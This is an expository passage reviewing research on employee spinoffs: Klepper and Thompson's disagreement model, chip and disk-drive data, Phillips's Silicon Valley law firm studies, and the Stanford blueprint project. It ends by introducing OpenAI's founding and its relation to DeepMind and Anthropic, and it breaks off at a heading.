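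### Motives in the chip industry

Klepper and Thompson also list 13 leading Silicon Valley chip spinoffs from 1957 to 1986 and briefly state why each one's founders left.

| Recorded motive | Spinoffs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement over technology | Amelco, Signetics, Linear, Cypress | 4 |
| Conflict with management plus a technical dispute or frustration | Fairchild, Intel | 2 |
| Conflict with management after an acquisition or the hiring of an outside chief executive | Electronic Arrays, AMD, VLSI, LSI Logic | 4 |
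| Conflict with an owner from another industry, and stock options | Intersil, National | 2 |
| Personal tensions | Zilog | 1 |

Technology was therefore an issue in six of the 13 cases, and conflict with management in eight. Two of Fairchild's spinoffs, National and AMD, later lost people in the same way. Linear's founders left National because they saw more potential in analog chips than it did, and Cypress's founders left AMD over a type of low-power chip.

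These short labels come from histories and from the founders' own testimony, and founders have a reason to remember being right and ignored. The entry for Intel includes technical frustration, which Moore later declined to give as his reason for leaving. The list covers only leading firms, so it does not show why people founded the less successful ones. No one knows how many managers stayed after their ideas were rejected. If most chip makers had disputes as fierce as Fairchild's, disputes alone would do little to explain why only some firms had spinoffs.

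### Five regularities

Statistical studies of whole industries avoid some of these problems because they include the failures and the firms that nobody left. Klepper and Thompson found five patterns that recur in most of the industries studied:

1. A firm's spinoff rate first rises and then falls with its age. In cars, lasers, chips and law firms it rose until about age 14. Disk drives and tires did not follow this pattern.
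2. Firms have more spinoffs around the time of an acquisition, especially by a company from another industry, or after a change of chief executive. Eriksson and Kuhn found a similar effect of new chief executives across the whole Danish private sector.
3. Better-performing firms have more spinoffs.
4. Better-performing firms have better-performing spinoffs, though not in lasers.
5. Spinoffs do better than other de novo firms, and at least as well as established companies that enter from related industries.

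Of the 153 firms that entered the disk drive industry between 1977 and 1997, Agarwal and colleagues counted 40 as spinoffs. One was Conner Peripherals, whose founders had worked at Seagate and Miniscribe, the two largest makers of 5.25-inch drives. Those companies had developed a smaller, 3.5-inch drive but decided not to sell it. However, King and Tucci, whose study Thompson and Klepper cite, found that more experienced disk drive makers were more likely to enter new markets.

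Agarwal and colleagues measured two kinds of know-how. For technology, they compared the amount of data a firm's drives could store per square inch with that of the best drive of the same diameter. For pioneering, they counted how often a firm sold drives of a new diameter in the first year that diameter was on the market. A third of the spinoffs from pioneering parents were pioneers themselves, against 7 percent of the other spinoffs. The resemblance between parents and spinoffs in technology was statistically significant but small. On a scale where 1 means the best drives available, a parent that scored 0.1 higher had spinoffs that scored about 0.015 higher over their lifetimes, after controls for age, sales and the state of the industry.

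Spinoffs in this industry survived better than any other kind of entrant, and firms of all kinds with better technology survived longer. But when April Franco, one of Agarwal's co-authors, and Darren Filson tested in 2006 whether spinoffs survived longer if their parents had better technology, they found no such link. If anything, Klepper and Thompson report, spinoffs from parents with better technology survived for less time. These results are compatible because a parent's technology had only a modest effect on its spinoff's technology, so any resulting benefit to survival could easily be too small to detect among 40 firms.

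### How a disagreement becomes a new firm

Klepper and Thompson built a mathematical model to see whether disagreement alone could produce all five patterns. In the model, a firm has to choose a strategy, represented by a single number x. The best strategy is another number, θ, which nobody knows. The firm's value is

A − (θ − x)²

where A is what the firm would be worth if it chose perfectly. Because the formula squares the error, an error twice as large costs four times as much.

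Each manager estimates θ from information that arrives over time. The firm adopts x, an average of these estimates weighted by each manager's influence. If a manager's estimate differs from x by Δ, the manager expects the firm to lose Δ² by not following it. The estimate may also be wrong, but that uncertainty reduces the expected value of the existing firm and a new one equally, so it does not affect the decision. The manager leaves as soon as Δ² is at least k, the cost of founding a firm.

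Suppose the number stands for the size of car a company should build. One manager favors 8 and all the others favor 2. If the manager has a quarter of the influence, the company chooses 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5. Then Δ is 4.5 and Δ² is 20.25, so the manager leaves if k, the cost of founding a firm, is 20.25 or less. With three quarters of the influence, the manager would raise the company's choice to 6.5. Δ would be 1.5 and Δ² would be 2.25, so the manager would stay unless k were 2.25 or less.

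The model explains departures after an acquisition this way. If a new owner cuts the manager's influence from three quarters to one quarter, the loss the manager expects becomes nine times as large, even though nobody's views about cars have changed.

Cheap capital lowers k, the cost of founding a firm. If k is 36, the disagreement Δ has to reach 6 before anyone leaves, so the manager with a Δ of 4.5 stays. If investors bring k down to 9, a Δ of 3 is enough and the manager leaves. Cutting k to a quarter therefore halves the disagreement needed. Venture capital financed five of the 13 chip spinoffs, including all four founded from 1979 onward. When capital is easy to raise, a spinoff is weaker evidence of a large disagreement with the parent. Threats like those Intel's founders planned to make against departing employees would raise k, although Klepper and Thompson left such threats out of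 the model.

The managers' continued disagreement was harder to explain. In theory, rational people who start with the same beliefs and keep telling each other their conclusions should end up agreeing. Klepper and Thompson therefore assume that in some firms one manager knows they have better information than the others, but the others treat it as no better than their own. The others give it too little weight, so the disagreement persists.

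With this assumption, the model reproduces all five patterns. Spinoffs are rare at young firms because managers start out agreeing, and at old firms because managers have had time to learn θ. This requires θ to stay the same for the life of the firm, which is an acknowledged limitation. The better-informed manager improves the parent's decisions before leaving, then makes good decisions at the new firm without having to compromise with other managers.

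Better firms may also have more spinoffs because, as Agarwal and colleagues argue, investors trust these firms' former employees more. In the model, this trust lowers k, so employees of better firms would leave over smaller disagreements.

### What founders would copy

Because the model includes only one choice, it doesn't directly predict which other practices a spinoff keeps. But it can be extended to a firm that makes many choices, on matters such as pay, testing and whom to hire, each with its own best value. Founders would have no reason to change a practice they agreed with, so the spinoff would copy the parent on everything except the point in dispute. To predict what Anthropic kept from OpenAI, for example, one would first need to know what its founders had objected to.

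The prediction is this simple only if a single dispute caused the departure. If losses add up across choices, a manager with a Δ of 4.5 on one matter expects the firm to lose 20.25, the same as a manager with a Δ of 1.5 on each of nine matters. The first manager's new firm would differ sharply from its parent in one respect, while the second's would differ slightly in nine and might look like a faithful copy.

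The parent would change as well. In the car example, the manager who favors 8 leaves and everyone else favors 2, so the company moves from 3.5 to 2. The manager left over a difference of 4.5, but the two firms are now 6 apart. Someone who compared them a few years later would attribute the whole gap to the founder, although a quarter of it came from the parent's move.

Evidence from the laser industry fits the prediction that founders copy whatever they did not dispute. Klepper and Sleeper (2005), in *Entry by Spinoffs*, used data on every laser maker up to 1994 and concluded that spinoffs inherit knowledge from their parents that shapes how they start out. Most of these spinoffs, including Uniphase, began with a type of laser that their parent already made. This evidence concerns products, and the prediction remains largely untested for management practices.

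Founders can also leave because they want to keep doing what the parent has always done. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point out that many spinoffs continued with old ideas that their parents were abandoning, and built a model that allows for both kinds of departure. When Xerox gave up helium-cadmium lasers after an internal dispute, some of its technical employees founded Omnichrome and went on making them. *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies*, a more recent theoretical paper, shows that a firm choosing whether to adopt a disruptive technology will often upset some of its people whichever way it decides, so the dispute need not reflect unusually poor management. In a case like Omnichrome's, a difference between the two companies is a sign of inheritance, because the spinoff has kept what the parent gave up.

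### Were the people who left right?

The model can't be used to answer this, because it assumes that the person who leaves is better informed. Klepper and Thompson acknowledge that the superior performance of spinoffs is "virtually built into the model". In the car example, the manager's decision depends on what the manager believes, not on the true value of θ. The new firm loses nothing if θ is 8 but loses 36 if θ is 2, in which case the colleagues the manager couldn't persuade were right.

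A parent company may be right to refuse even a good idea. Babina and Howell, in *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D*, found that when companies spend more on research, more of their employees leave to join the founding teams of start-ups. These start-ups are more likely to be outside the employer's industry, which suggests that the parent would have had to diversify, at some cost, to use the ideas itself.

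In their 2005 paper, Thompson and Klepper had instead assumed that no manager is better informed, but that every manager gives too much weight to their own information compared with that of their colleagues. They call this "solipsism", and others have treated it as a form of overconfidence. This assumption also leads to disputes, to departures that peak in a firm's middle age, and to a burst of spinoffs after an acquisition. But it makes the spinoff worse than its parent on average, because the combined opinion of several managers is likely to be closer to the truth than the opinion of the manager who disagrees with it most. Cheap capital widens this gap, since managers need less evidence for their views before it makes sense to leave.

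Among 145 car spinoffs and their 88 parents, 9 percent of the spinoffs and 26 percent of the parents were still making cars at age 20, and 3 and 11 percent were at age 40. The comparison favors the parents, though, because a firm has to survive for some time to have a spinoff. The difference was much smaller among firms that reached 20. About a third of those spinoffs and two fifths of those parents went on to reach 40, but these figures rest on only a few dozen firms.

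The overconfidence version also wrongly predicts that better firms have fewer spinoffs. Thompson and Klepper suggested correcting this by letting spinoffs inherit some of the quality of their parent's decision-making, but they left open whether that quality came from learning or from selection. In the 2009 model, the well-informed manager already has an advantage when joining the parent, and contributes to the success of the parent and then the spinoff. Good parents would then have good spinoffs even if the founders had learned nothing from them.

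## What Silicon Valley law firms passed on to their offshoots

The studies of car, chip and laser makers tracked products and survival, and contain little about how spinoffs treated their staff. Law firms are better suited to that question. They own little machinery, so lawyers who leave to found a firm take mainly knowledge, clients and ways of working, and the old firm can do little to stop them. The public Martindale-Hubbell Law Directory also shows who worked where each year. The sociologist Damon Phillips used it in two studies of Silicon Valley law firms to test whether a firm's parentage affected its survival (2002) and its promotion of women (2005).

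### Tracing five decades of founders

Silicon Valley had six law partnerships in 1946 and 209, with 2,375 lawyers, in 1996. For the 2002 study, Phillips followed all 513 partnerships that appeared in the directory over those fifty years. Phillips counted a firm as offspring if at least one founder had worked for another Silicon Valley firm in the previous three years. This was true of 137 firms, or 27 percent.

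The directory does not show how much founders took with them, so Phillips used their former rank as a stand-in, assuming that higher-ranking founders take more. That seems a safe assumption about clients, but less so about habits. Associates are salaried lawyers who do research and draft documents under supervision. Partners own the firm, share its profits and advise its clients. Phillips treated name partners as a separate group. Their surnames appear in the firm's name, and they usually handle the most important clients.

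Phillips then estimated each firm's failure hazard, which is roughly the chance that a firm open at the start of a year will close during it. The average was about 8 percent a year. Using yearly chances let Phillips include firms that were still open in 1996 without guessing how long they would last. A firm counted as failed if it left the directory or shrank to one lawyer, and stayed that way for three years. By this definition, 333 of the 513 firms failed.

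The table converts Phillips's main estimates into multiples of the hazard, so 2 means twice the risk of failure and 0.5 means half.

| Firm | Compared with | Hazard multiplied by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring in its first six years | De novo firm of the same age | 0.6 | Significant |
| Offspring of a name partner | Offspring of an associate | 0.4 | Significant |
| Offspring of a recently failed parent | Other offspring | 2.3 | Significant |
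| Offspring with several parents | Offspring with one parent | 2.4 | Marginal |
| Parent just after a founding departure | Firm with no such departure | 4.1 | Significant |

### Which offspring survived

After about six years, the offspring had no clear advantage over de novo firms. Their founders were slightly younger on average and most of their founding teams were no larger, so age and numbers don't explain the early advantage. A head start in local clients and contacts would explain the pattern well, because other firms would acquire these in time, though a ready-made way of running the office would explain it too. Phillips acknowledged that the effects of resources and routines were hard to separate.

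Firms from failed parents survived poorly, which suggested to Phillips that founders carry over bad routines as well as good ones, although these founders may instead have left with few clients. Phillips found that the offspring did not fail mainly while they were young, which is evidence against the possibility that the split itself fatally weakened both firms. Failing firms may also have employed weaker lawyers, which would be selection rather than inheritance, but the directory contains no measure of ability.

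Coming from a large parent helped founders of lower rank, but firms started by former name partners did slightly worse the larger the parent had been. Phillips suggested that senior people at a large firm are more attached to its routines, which may be too complex for a small new firm. If so, founders can copy practices that harm their new firms.

Only 19 firms had more than one parent. Their estimated hazard was 2.4 times that of firms with one parent, but with so few cases, the margin of error runs from slightly below 1 to almost 7. This is weak evidence for the penalty Phillips expected from clashing routines.

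### What happened to the parent

When a lawyer left to found a new firm, the parent firm's risk of failure rose more than fourfold. The risk then fell by about a tenth each year, so after seven years it was still about double what it would otherwise have been. Phillips controlled for the share of lawyers at each rank who left for any reason, so this increase comes on top of the usual harm from losing lawyers who retire or change jobs.

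The damage was clearest when a name partner left, while the effect was borderline for other partners. When an associate left a small firm to found another, the parent's hazard of failure fell, perhaps because the two firms then helped each other. Some former associates got referrals from their old firm. The parent's hazard rose most when the new firm practiced the same kinds of law. If the new firm worked in no more than a quarter of the parent's practice areas, the hazard was about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. If it worked in more than half of them, the hazard was about seven times as high. Competition for clients is the obvious explanation, but Phillips had no reliable client records to test it.

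The cause could also run the other way, with lawyers founding new firms because the old one was already failing. To test this, Phillips estimated each firm's risk of failure from its size, age, growth and similar facts, and found that firms at high risk were not significantly more likely to produce offspring. This makes the reverse explanation less likely, although partners would know about a lost client or a bitter quarrel long before either showed up in the directory.

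Later research supports part of this account. *Who Leaves, to Go Where, and Does It Matter?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2009) used census records on law firms in ten American states. Each employee who left for a new firm reduced the old firm's revenue per employee by $269, or about $23,000 in total for an average firm of 85 people. Departures to established firms had no significant effect. The harm to the old firm rose with the departing employee's pay, much as it had risen with rank in Phillips's study. A firm of average size lost about $193,000 in revenue if the employee had earned between $100,000 and $300,000, and about $1 million if the employee had earned between $300,000 and $5 million.

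Campbell and colleagues had to estimate revenue, and they used a firm's total pay because law firms distribute almost everything they earn. Losing a highly paid lawyer would therefore lower the estimate automatically, wherever the lawyer went, so this can't explain why only departures to new firms did harm. The published version, *Who leaves, where to, and why worry?* (2012), reports that higher earners were less likely than others to leave, but more likely to start a firm if they did.

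A larger study casts doubt on how general the effect is. *High-Performer Mobility to Entrepreneurship and Parent-Firm Performance* (Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl, 2022) followed 30,911 Danish firms from 2000 to 2013 and tracked departures by people in the top quarter of their firm's pay. These departures shortened the firm's life wherever the people went. In industries that depend on personal ties with clients, such as law and accounting, departures to spinoffs were on average no worse for the parent's survival than other departures. They did extra harm only when the people who left had been there a long time, and the extra harm in these industries was about twice as large as in the full sample.

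The two results may differ partly because the Danish study included only parents with at least ten full-time employees, while many of Phillips's firms had only a handful of lawyers. Phillips had warned that spinoffs might harm only small and medium-sized parents. Gjerløv-Juel and Dahl did agree with Phillips that people who left for spinoffs were not generally escaping failing firms, since they found that growing firms lost more of their high earners to spinoffs.

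### Whether the offspring promoted women

Survival is only indirect evidence of what founders carried with them. The 2005 study bears more directly on culture because it concerns the promotion of women to partner, a practice closely tied to values. Partnership usually brings the largest rise in income of a lawyer's career and a share in running the firm. More than half of the parent firms that had employed women as associates never made one a partner.

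A law firm's stated policy was a poor guide to its record on women partners. Phillips cites research showing that flexible hours can help women become partners, while part-time work and maternity leave can hurt their chances if the firm later holds the missing hours against them. Cynthia Fuchs Epstein and colleagues reported in 1995 that the most family-friendly law firms had the worst record on women partners. A well-meaning founder could therefore copy the parent firm's generous leave policy and still end up with the same all-male partnership.

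Phillips followed 134 offspring firms founded after 1962, because no firm in the sample had a woman associate before 1963. Each firm stayed in the analysis until it had its first woman partner or closed, or until 1996 if neither happened. Only 18 had a woman partner in that time.

The main explanatory measure was the share of the parent firm's life, up to the founder's departure, during which it had at least one woman partner. Suppose a firm promotes its first woman partner in year 5, and another lawyer joins in year 15 and leaves in year 20 to found a new firm. If the woman is still a partner then, the parent scores 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The founder has also worked alongside her for five years, which Phillips recorded separately as personal contact. If the woman had left in year 10, the parent would score 5 out of 20, or 0.25, and the founder's personal contact would be zero. Founders who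 had never worked with a woman partner, but whose parent firm once had one, made up 26 percent of the sample.

Phillips also measured the share of the parent firm's life during which it had women associates. He predicted that founders would be more likely to promote a woman if their old firm had never employed women lawyers than if it had long had women associates but never women partners. In the second case, they would have inherited a system that kept women in junior posts, rather than no system for dealing with women's careers.

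As predicted, offspring were more likely to promote a woman if their parent had a long history of women partners, and less likely if the parent had a long history of women associates. Both effects remained after Phillips allowed for the offspring's size, growth, location and areas of law, and for the general rise in women partners.

### Routines or attitudes?

Personal contact with women partners made no detectable difference. Contact with women associates seemed to make founders less likely to promote women, but that effect became too uncertain to detect once Phillips included the parent's history. The two measures were strongly correlated, so the model could not easily separate their effects. Among the 100 firms with only men as founders, both kinds of contact had the expected effects, though Phillips cautioned that these models were less likely to produce stable estimates.

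This modestly supports the view that founders transferred routines more than attitudes. A founder who never met the firm's woman partner could still copy the arrangements that had helped her succeed, such as mentoring or flexible hours. But a founder could also pick up a view of women's abilities from colleagues who had worked with her. Phillips found that a woman partner's presence had more influence if it came shortly before the founder left, which fits either explanation.

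To control for selection, Phillips included the proportion of women among the partners and associates in the year each founder joined the parent. Founders who joined firms with more women partners were more likely to promote women later. The parent's history still had an effect after this control, so selection as Phillips measured it did not explain the whole result.

However, the control only covers what the directory showed in a single year. A job applicant might have chosen a firm for its reputation, or because the partners seemed open-minded at the interview. The control could also remove some real inheritance, since founders who joined a firm with women partners had longer to learn from it. It therefore can't show how much of the resemblance was inherited and how much came from the founders' choice of firm.

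Phillips also compared offspring with de novo firms, using all 421 partnerships founded after 1962. Overall, offspring were neither more nor less likely than de novo firms to have a woman partner. But offspring were more likely to promote a woman to partner if their parents had had women partners, and less likely if their parents had employed women as associates for more than a quarter of their existence. Offspring of parents with no women lawyers did not differ clearly from de novo firms. We would expect this pattern if firms inherited their practices from their parents. The two opposite effects canceled out in the average, so comparing only averages would have made parentage seem irrelevant.

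### Associates copied more than partners

About a third of the observations came from firms founded by former associates. The parent's history was a much stronger predictor for these firms than for those founded by former partners. With the history score set at 0.5, Phillips reports that the effect of women partners was 2.84 times as strong for former associates, and the effect of women associates was 3.31 times as strong. These figures compare effects on the model's logarithmic scale, so they do not mean that former associates promoted women about three times as often.

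Phillips offers several reasons. Associates had usually worked for only one firm and had little part in debates about how to run it, so they knew few alternatives. They also had less standing with clients and could gain some by resembling an established firm. And they needed income quickly, so they had less time to design something new.

Partners, by contrast, often left because they disagreed with how the firm worked. Phillips bases this claim on other writing about the profession, and the directory does not record why anyone left. Craig Johnson, a key partner at Wilson Sonsini, the leading law firm in Silicon Valley, helped found Venture Law Group partly to change how lawyers organized their work, became partners and shared profits. According to press accounts, clients noticed no difference in how the new firm dealt with them. This fits the idea that founders change what they objected to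 and keep the rest, but it is only one example.

This seems to conflict with the 2002 study, which assumed that founders of higher rank transferred more. In that study, firms founded by name partners resembled their parents more closely than other offspring did, both in their areas of law and in their number of associates per partner. Phillips later suggested that former partners keep the routines that concern clients, while former associates copy the way the firm organizes its work. That would explain the similar areas of law but not the similar ratio of associates to partners, because the 2005 study used that ratio to measure how a firm organized its work.

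Money may be part of the explanation. A name partner who brings many clients can afford to hire associates at once, while a former associate may have to wait. The new firm's ratio of associates to partners would then depend on what the founders could afford as well as what they wanted to copy. In any case, a founder's rank at the parent firm probably affects what kinds of things they take from it as well as how much.

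Phillips used the ratio to test whether offspring that organize work as their parent did also follow its record on women more closely. They did for the parent's history of women partners, but not clearly for its history of women associates. The result for partners passed the usual threshold for statistical significance only because Phillips used a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction.

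### Eighteen firms and thirty variables

The main models in the 2005 study used around 30 variables to explain 18 promotions. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per variable, which would mean about 300 promotions. With so few promotions, the peculiarities of a few firms can look like general effects, and the estimated effects can be too large.

Taken literally, the main estimate implies that a firm whose parent scored 0.75 would promote a woman at about 86 times the rate of a firm whose parent scored 0.25. The margin of error runs from about 7 times to more than 1,000 times, and with so little data even that range is unreliable. The estimated effect of joining a firm with more women partners also more than tripled as Phillips added other variables to the model. The direction of these effects may be right, but their size is not believable. The comparison with de novo firms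 is more reliable because it draws on about 51 promotions, though its models were almost as complicated.

Phillips did not observe what founders copied, so part of the resemblance could have come from some other trait that a parent and its offspring shared, such as a type of client. Both studies also use the same directory and many of the same firms, so the 2005 results do not independently confirm the 2002 ones.

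Phillips also expected the findings to apply only under certain conditions. The way a firm organizes work has to be central to its identity, and founders must be able to reproduce it cheaply, as they can where the main assets are people. (An AI lab meets that condition only in part, since it also needs a great deal of computing hardware.)

Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein (2019) later tested Phillips's general claim more directly in *Falling Not Far from the Tree*. They surveyed organizations about their practices and used official records to link start-ups to the founders' earlier employers. A start-up's practices overlapped almost 10 percent more with its parent's than with those of other organizations. This supports the general claim with evidence about the practices themselves, although it does not test the finding on women partners. The difference was not large. In about 30 percent of comparisons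 between a start-up and an established organization its founders had not come from, the two were at least as similar as the average start-up and its parent.

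## How long founders' ideas last in Silicon Valley start-ups

A practice that founders bring from an old employer matters little if the new firm soon drops it. In the mid-1990s James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton started the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies to study how young technology firms develop ways of managing people. They recorded each founder's blueprint for managing people, checked whether the firm still followed it some years later, and tracked what happened to firms that had changed it.

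### The interviews and the five blueprints

According to Baron, Hannan and Burton's *Labor Pains* (2001), the team chose Silicon Valley firms that had at least ten employees and were no more than about ten years old. It approached 376, mostly in 1994 and 1995, and 173 took part. Most made computers, software, telecommunications equipment, chips or medical products, and the typical firm was six years old.

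Interviewers asked a founder of each firm about having "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" at the start. They asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. The answers differed on three points:

1. Why people would stay. Some founders relied on a sense of belonging, which the researchers called "love". Others relied on interesting work or on money.
2. How the firm would control work. It could depend on colleagues and a shared culture, on employees' professional standards, on formal procedures or on direct supervision.
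3. How the firm would select people. Some founders wanted skills they could use at once, some wanted long-term potential, and some wanted people who would fit in.

These choices allow 36 combinations, but five covered more than half of the founders. The counts in the table come from *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), which compared founders' and chief executives' answers at 156 of the project's firms.

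| Blueprint | Why people stay | Control of work | Basis for hiring | Firms founded on it | Firms that still had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Work | Colleagues and culture | Skills | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Work | Professional standards | Potential | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Love | Colleagues and culture | Fit | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Work | Formal procedures | Skills | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Direct supervision | Skills | 5 | 3 |

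An engineering firm works like a project team, staffed by people who can already do the job and want a hard problem. A star firm is like a university laboratory that recruits promising scientists and gives them autonomy. A commitment firm is meant to be like a family, and its local model was Hewlett-Packard. In one bureaucratic firm, the founder's first task as chief executive was to write an employee handbook, although the company was still small. An autocratic firm resembles an early factory, where the boss gives orders and pays people to follow them.

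The types describe how founders meant to manage people, not what values they wanted the firm to have, so two commitment firms could both hire for fit but hold opposite values.

Two researchers classified the answers separately and then compared their results. When an answer was unclear, they recorded it as interesting work, control by colleagues or hiring for skills, the three choices that make up the engineering blueprint. One founder told the interviewers there had been "absolutely zero plan" for managing employees. If the researchers classified many such founders as engineering, the most common blueprint included many founders who had no blueprint.

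### How many firms kept their blueprint

At 94 of the 156 firms, or 60 percent, the founder and the current chief executive gave answers of the same type. About 46 firms would have matched by chance. But at 48 of the 94, neither person's answers fitted any of the five types, and some of these firms had moved from one unclassified combination to another. Counting those moves as changes, about half of the firms had changed their blueprint. Twelve of the 49 engineering firms became bureaucracies, the most common switch between the five types, but no commitment firm did.

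Firms were much more likely to keep their founding blueprint when their founders still ran them. Of the 60 firms that had hired a chief executive from outside, 18 kept the blueprint on all three points, compared with 63 of the other 96. Part of this difference may come from the method, because a founder who still ran the firm could answer both questions, and people tend to describe their own views as consistent.

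Boards may also hire outsiders because they want the firm to change. *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, a recent study of start-ups across the United States, avoids this problem by examining founders who died prematurely. Start-ups that lost a founder this way became less likely to change, especially in a recession. One explanation is that founders are unusually good at bringing together the resources that change requires. Administrative records are unlikely to capture a founder's ideas about managing people, so this finding does not directly contradict the Stanford results. But it suggests that blueprints at the Stanford firms changed more because of who came in than because the founder had left.

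The number of managers provides better evidence of a lasting imprint. In *Building the iron cage*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (1999) found that the founder's blueprint predicted how heavily a firm relied on managers and administrators years later, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. A new chief executive's ideas may therefore take a long time to change the firm's structure. The result also makes it less likely that founders had revised their memories to match the present, because the current chief executive's answers should then have predicted the firm's current reliance on managers at least as well.

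Founders also influence who runs the firm after them. In *Founding the future*, Beckman and Burton (2008) found that the founding team's earlier experience and the first set of management posts limited what later top teams looked like. The first person to hold a particular job can have a similar influence. People in young firms stayed longer in a post if they resembled its first holder, even when their background was unusual for that kind of work.

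### What changing the blueprint cost

Baron and colleagues had staff turnover figures for 101 firms from 1991 to 1995. On average, about 13 percent of a firm's employees left each year. Their simplest estimate implies yearly turnover of about 10 percent in firms that had kept their blueprint and about 24 percent in firms that had changed all three choices. (The paper puts the gap at 3.9 percentage points, but this is a mistake. Its model predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between two predictions instead of squaring each prediction before subtracting.) Controlling for the firm's size, age, industry and finances barely changed the estimate.

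The people who left seem to have been mainly long-serving staff. For each of the three choices a firm had changed, the share of employees with at least five years' service was about 5 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5 points higher. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the firm's recent turnover. Revenue also grew more slowly at firms with higher turnover, although only 54 firms had the figures needed to test this.

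Turnover was especially high at firms that gave up a star or commitment blueprint and at firms that moved to autocracy. But several of these comparisons depend on very few firms. For example, the finding that turnover fell when a bureaucracy adopted the engineering blueprint comes from a single company.

Employee turnover was higher in years when the chief executive changed, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes to the blueprint. There was also a hint that changing the blueprint caused more departures when the original chief executive made the change and stayed on. Baron and colleagues suggest that employees see this as a broken promise, because the founder made the original bargain with them.

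Hannan and colleagues then followed the firms until June 2001. By their count, 28 of 154 failed, meaning that they closed, vanished or sold themselves in what observers described as a failure. Changing the blueprint roughly tripled the risk of failure, whether or not an outsider had taken over. An outsider who kept the blueprint made no detectable difference, but only 18 firms had one, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The model also used 21 variables to explain 28 failures, which are far too few for a precise estimate, though the imbalance is less extreme than in Phillips's study of women partners.

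Neither changing the blueprint nor hiring an outside chief executive had a clear effect on whether a firm listed on the stock market. Among the 42 firms that listed, market value grew about 5 percent a month more slowly if the firm had changed its blueprint under the same leadership. Hannan and colleagues calculate that after three years a firm with a stable blueprint would be worth nearly six times as much as an otherwise identical one that had changed. An effect that large is hard to believe when the evidence comes from 42 firms during a stock market bubble and its collapse.

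None of the 11 firms founded on the commitment blueprint failed, and they went public at about three times the rate of engineering firms. *Commitment Counts*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, presented the project's results to managers as a way to improve a start-up's odds of going public. But 11 firms is a small sample. Even if each had faced the same risk of failure as the average firm in the study, the chance of all 11 surviving would have been more than one in ten.

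Existing trouble could also have led to both the change of blueprint and the turnover. A firm that is losing customers, for example, may hire a new chief executive, adopt a new blueprint and lose staff. The researchers did not know when each blueprint had changed, so some of the turnover they measured may have come before the change. The link with turnover remained after they accounted for layoffs, financial and legal trouble, and departures of executives. In the study of failures, they had recorded the change before the firm failed, so the failure could not have caused it, but a problem that the directors already knew about and the researchers did not could still have caused the change.

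The setting probably also made changes more disruptive. Skilled staff in Silicon Valley could easily find another job in the late 1990s, so people who disliked a new blueprint could leave. Where jobs are scarce, they might stay. But the study also covered roughly the first year of the downturn that began in March 2000, and Hannan and colleagues report similar results for the boom and the bust. It included no firms from other regions, and Baron and colleagues do not claim that the five types exist elsewhere.

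### Where founders got their blueprints

Burton (2001), in *The Company They Keep*, found that a firm's industry partly explained which blueprint it had. Of the 26 medical and research firms, 11 had a star blueprint, compared with 2 of the other 128. Many scientists at the medical and research firms came from universities, which work much like firms with a star blueprint. By the definition used in studies of spinoffs, a biotechnology firm founded by professors is a de novo firm, but its founders may have brought a complete way of working with them from their university.

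A firm's industry only partly explained which organizational blueprint its founders chose. The engineering blueprint was the most common in electronics, but only 44 of 121 firms had it, and direct competitors often organized themselves quite differently. Burton could not explain these differences by the firms' business strategies alone, and found no clear effect of having venture capitalists as important partners.

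The interviews suggested that founders arrived at a blueprint in three ways. Some gave it no thought and probably ended up with whatever was normal in their industry. Some chose one for business reasons. For example, one founder knew that an obscure company could not attract the best people, so he or she recruited through personal relationships. Others acted on principle, and many of them strongly disliked how their former employers had worked and wanted to build the opposite. Burton does not say how many founders fell into each group.

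Founders could also have borrowed from companies they knew only by reputation, such as Hewlett-Packard, which was very well known in the area. In that case the blueprint would have spread by diffusion, even if the founder had left another company in the same industry.

Burton found that founding teams with more former senior managers, or more people from sales, marketing and finance, were more likely to choose blueprints that departed sharply from the norm in their industry. Similarly, Phillips found that former partners copied their old law firm's treatment of women less closely than former associates did. But Burton compared founders with their industry, not with their previous employers, so a founder whose blueprint looks original may have copied it from an unusual employer.

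### From one firm to the next

The Stanford project is better evidence of persistence within a firm than of transmission to another. Within a firm, new employees learn from the people already there, and the handbook, pay scales and managers remain when a chief executive leaves. A spinoff starts without any of these, so its founders have to remember how the old firm worked and decide to repeat it. A blueprint can last for decades at a parent without reaching any of its spinoffs. It can also survive elsewhere after the parent stops using it, as helium-cadmium lasers did after Xerox stopped using them.

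To test whether founders took their blueprints from previous employers, the researchers would have needed to know those employers' blueprints. The career histories they collected listed the founders' past jobs but not how each employer had managed its staff.

About half of these firms changed their blueprint within roughly their first decade, so spinoff founders who left the same parent a few years apart could have learned different ways of running a company. A firm that changes its blueprint also tends to lose the people who know the old one best. If some of them start a company, they may bring the way of working that the parent has just abandoned. This is a guess, because nobody on the project followed the people who left, but it fits the cases in which founders left after a new owner or chief executive arrived.

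Newer research compares start-ups directly with their founders' former employers. *Falling Not Far from the Tree* found the modest overlap in practices described earlier. In a later paper, Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein (2020) note evidence that start-ups often mirror existing organizations, although people expect them to bring new practices. They also distinguish practices that concern strategy from those that concern staff. Only staff practices belong to a blueprint in the Stanford sense, so a spinoff could copy its parent's market strategy and still manage its people quite differently.

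## OpenAI's founding and its link to DeepMind

OpenAI's link to DeepMind is much weaker than Anthropic's link to OpenAI, though popular histories of AI often present the three as generations of one family. Anthropic fits the definition of a spinoff because its founders had worked at OpenAI. Nobody is known to have left a permanent job at DeepMind to found OpenAI, though at least two of OpenAI's founders had spent time there as graduate students. The people who proposed OpenAI did so largely because they didn't want DeepMind's owner, Google, to build advanced AI first.

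### DeepMind's founders and their views on risk

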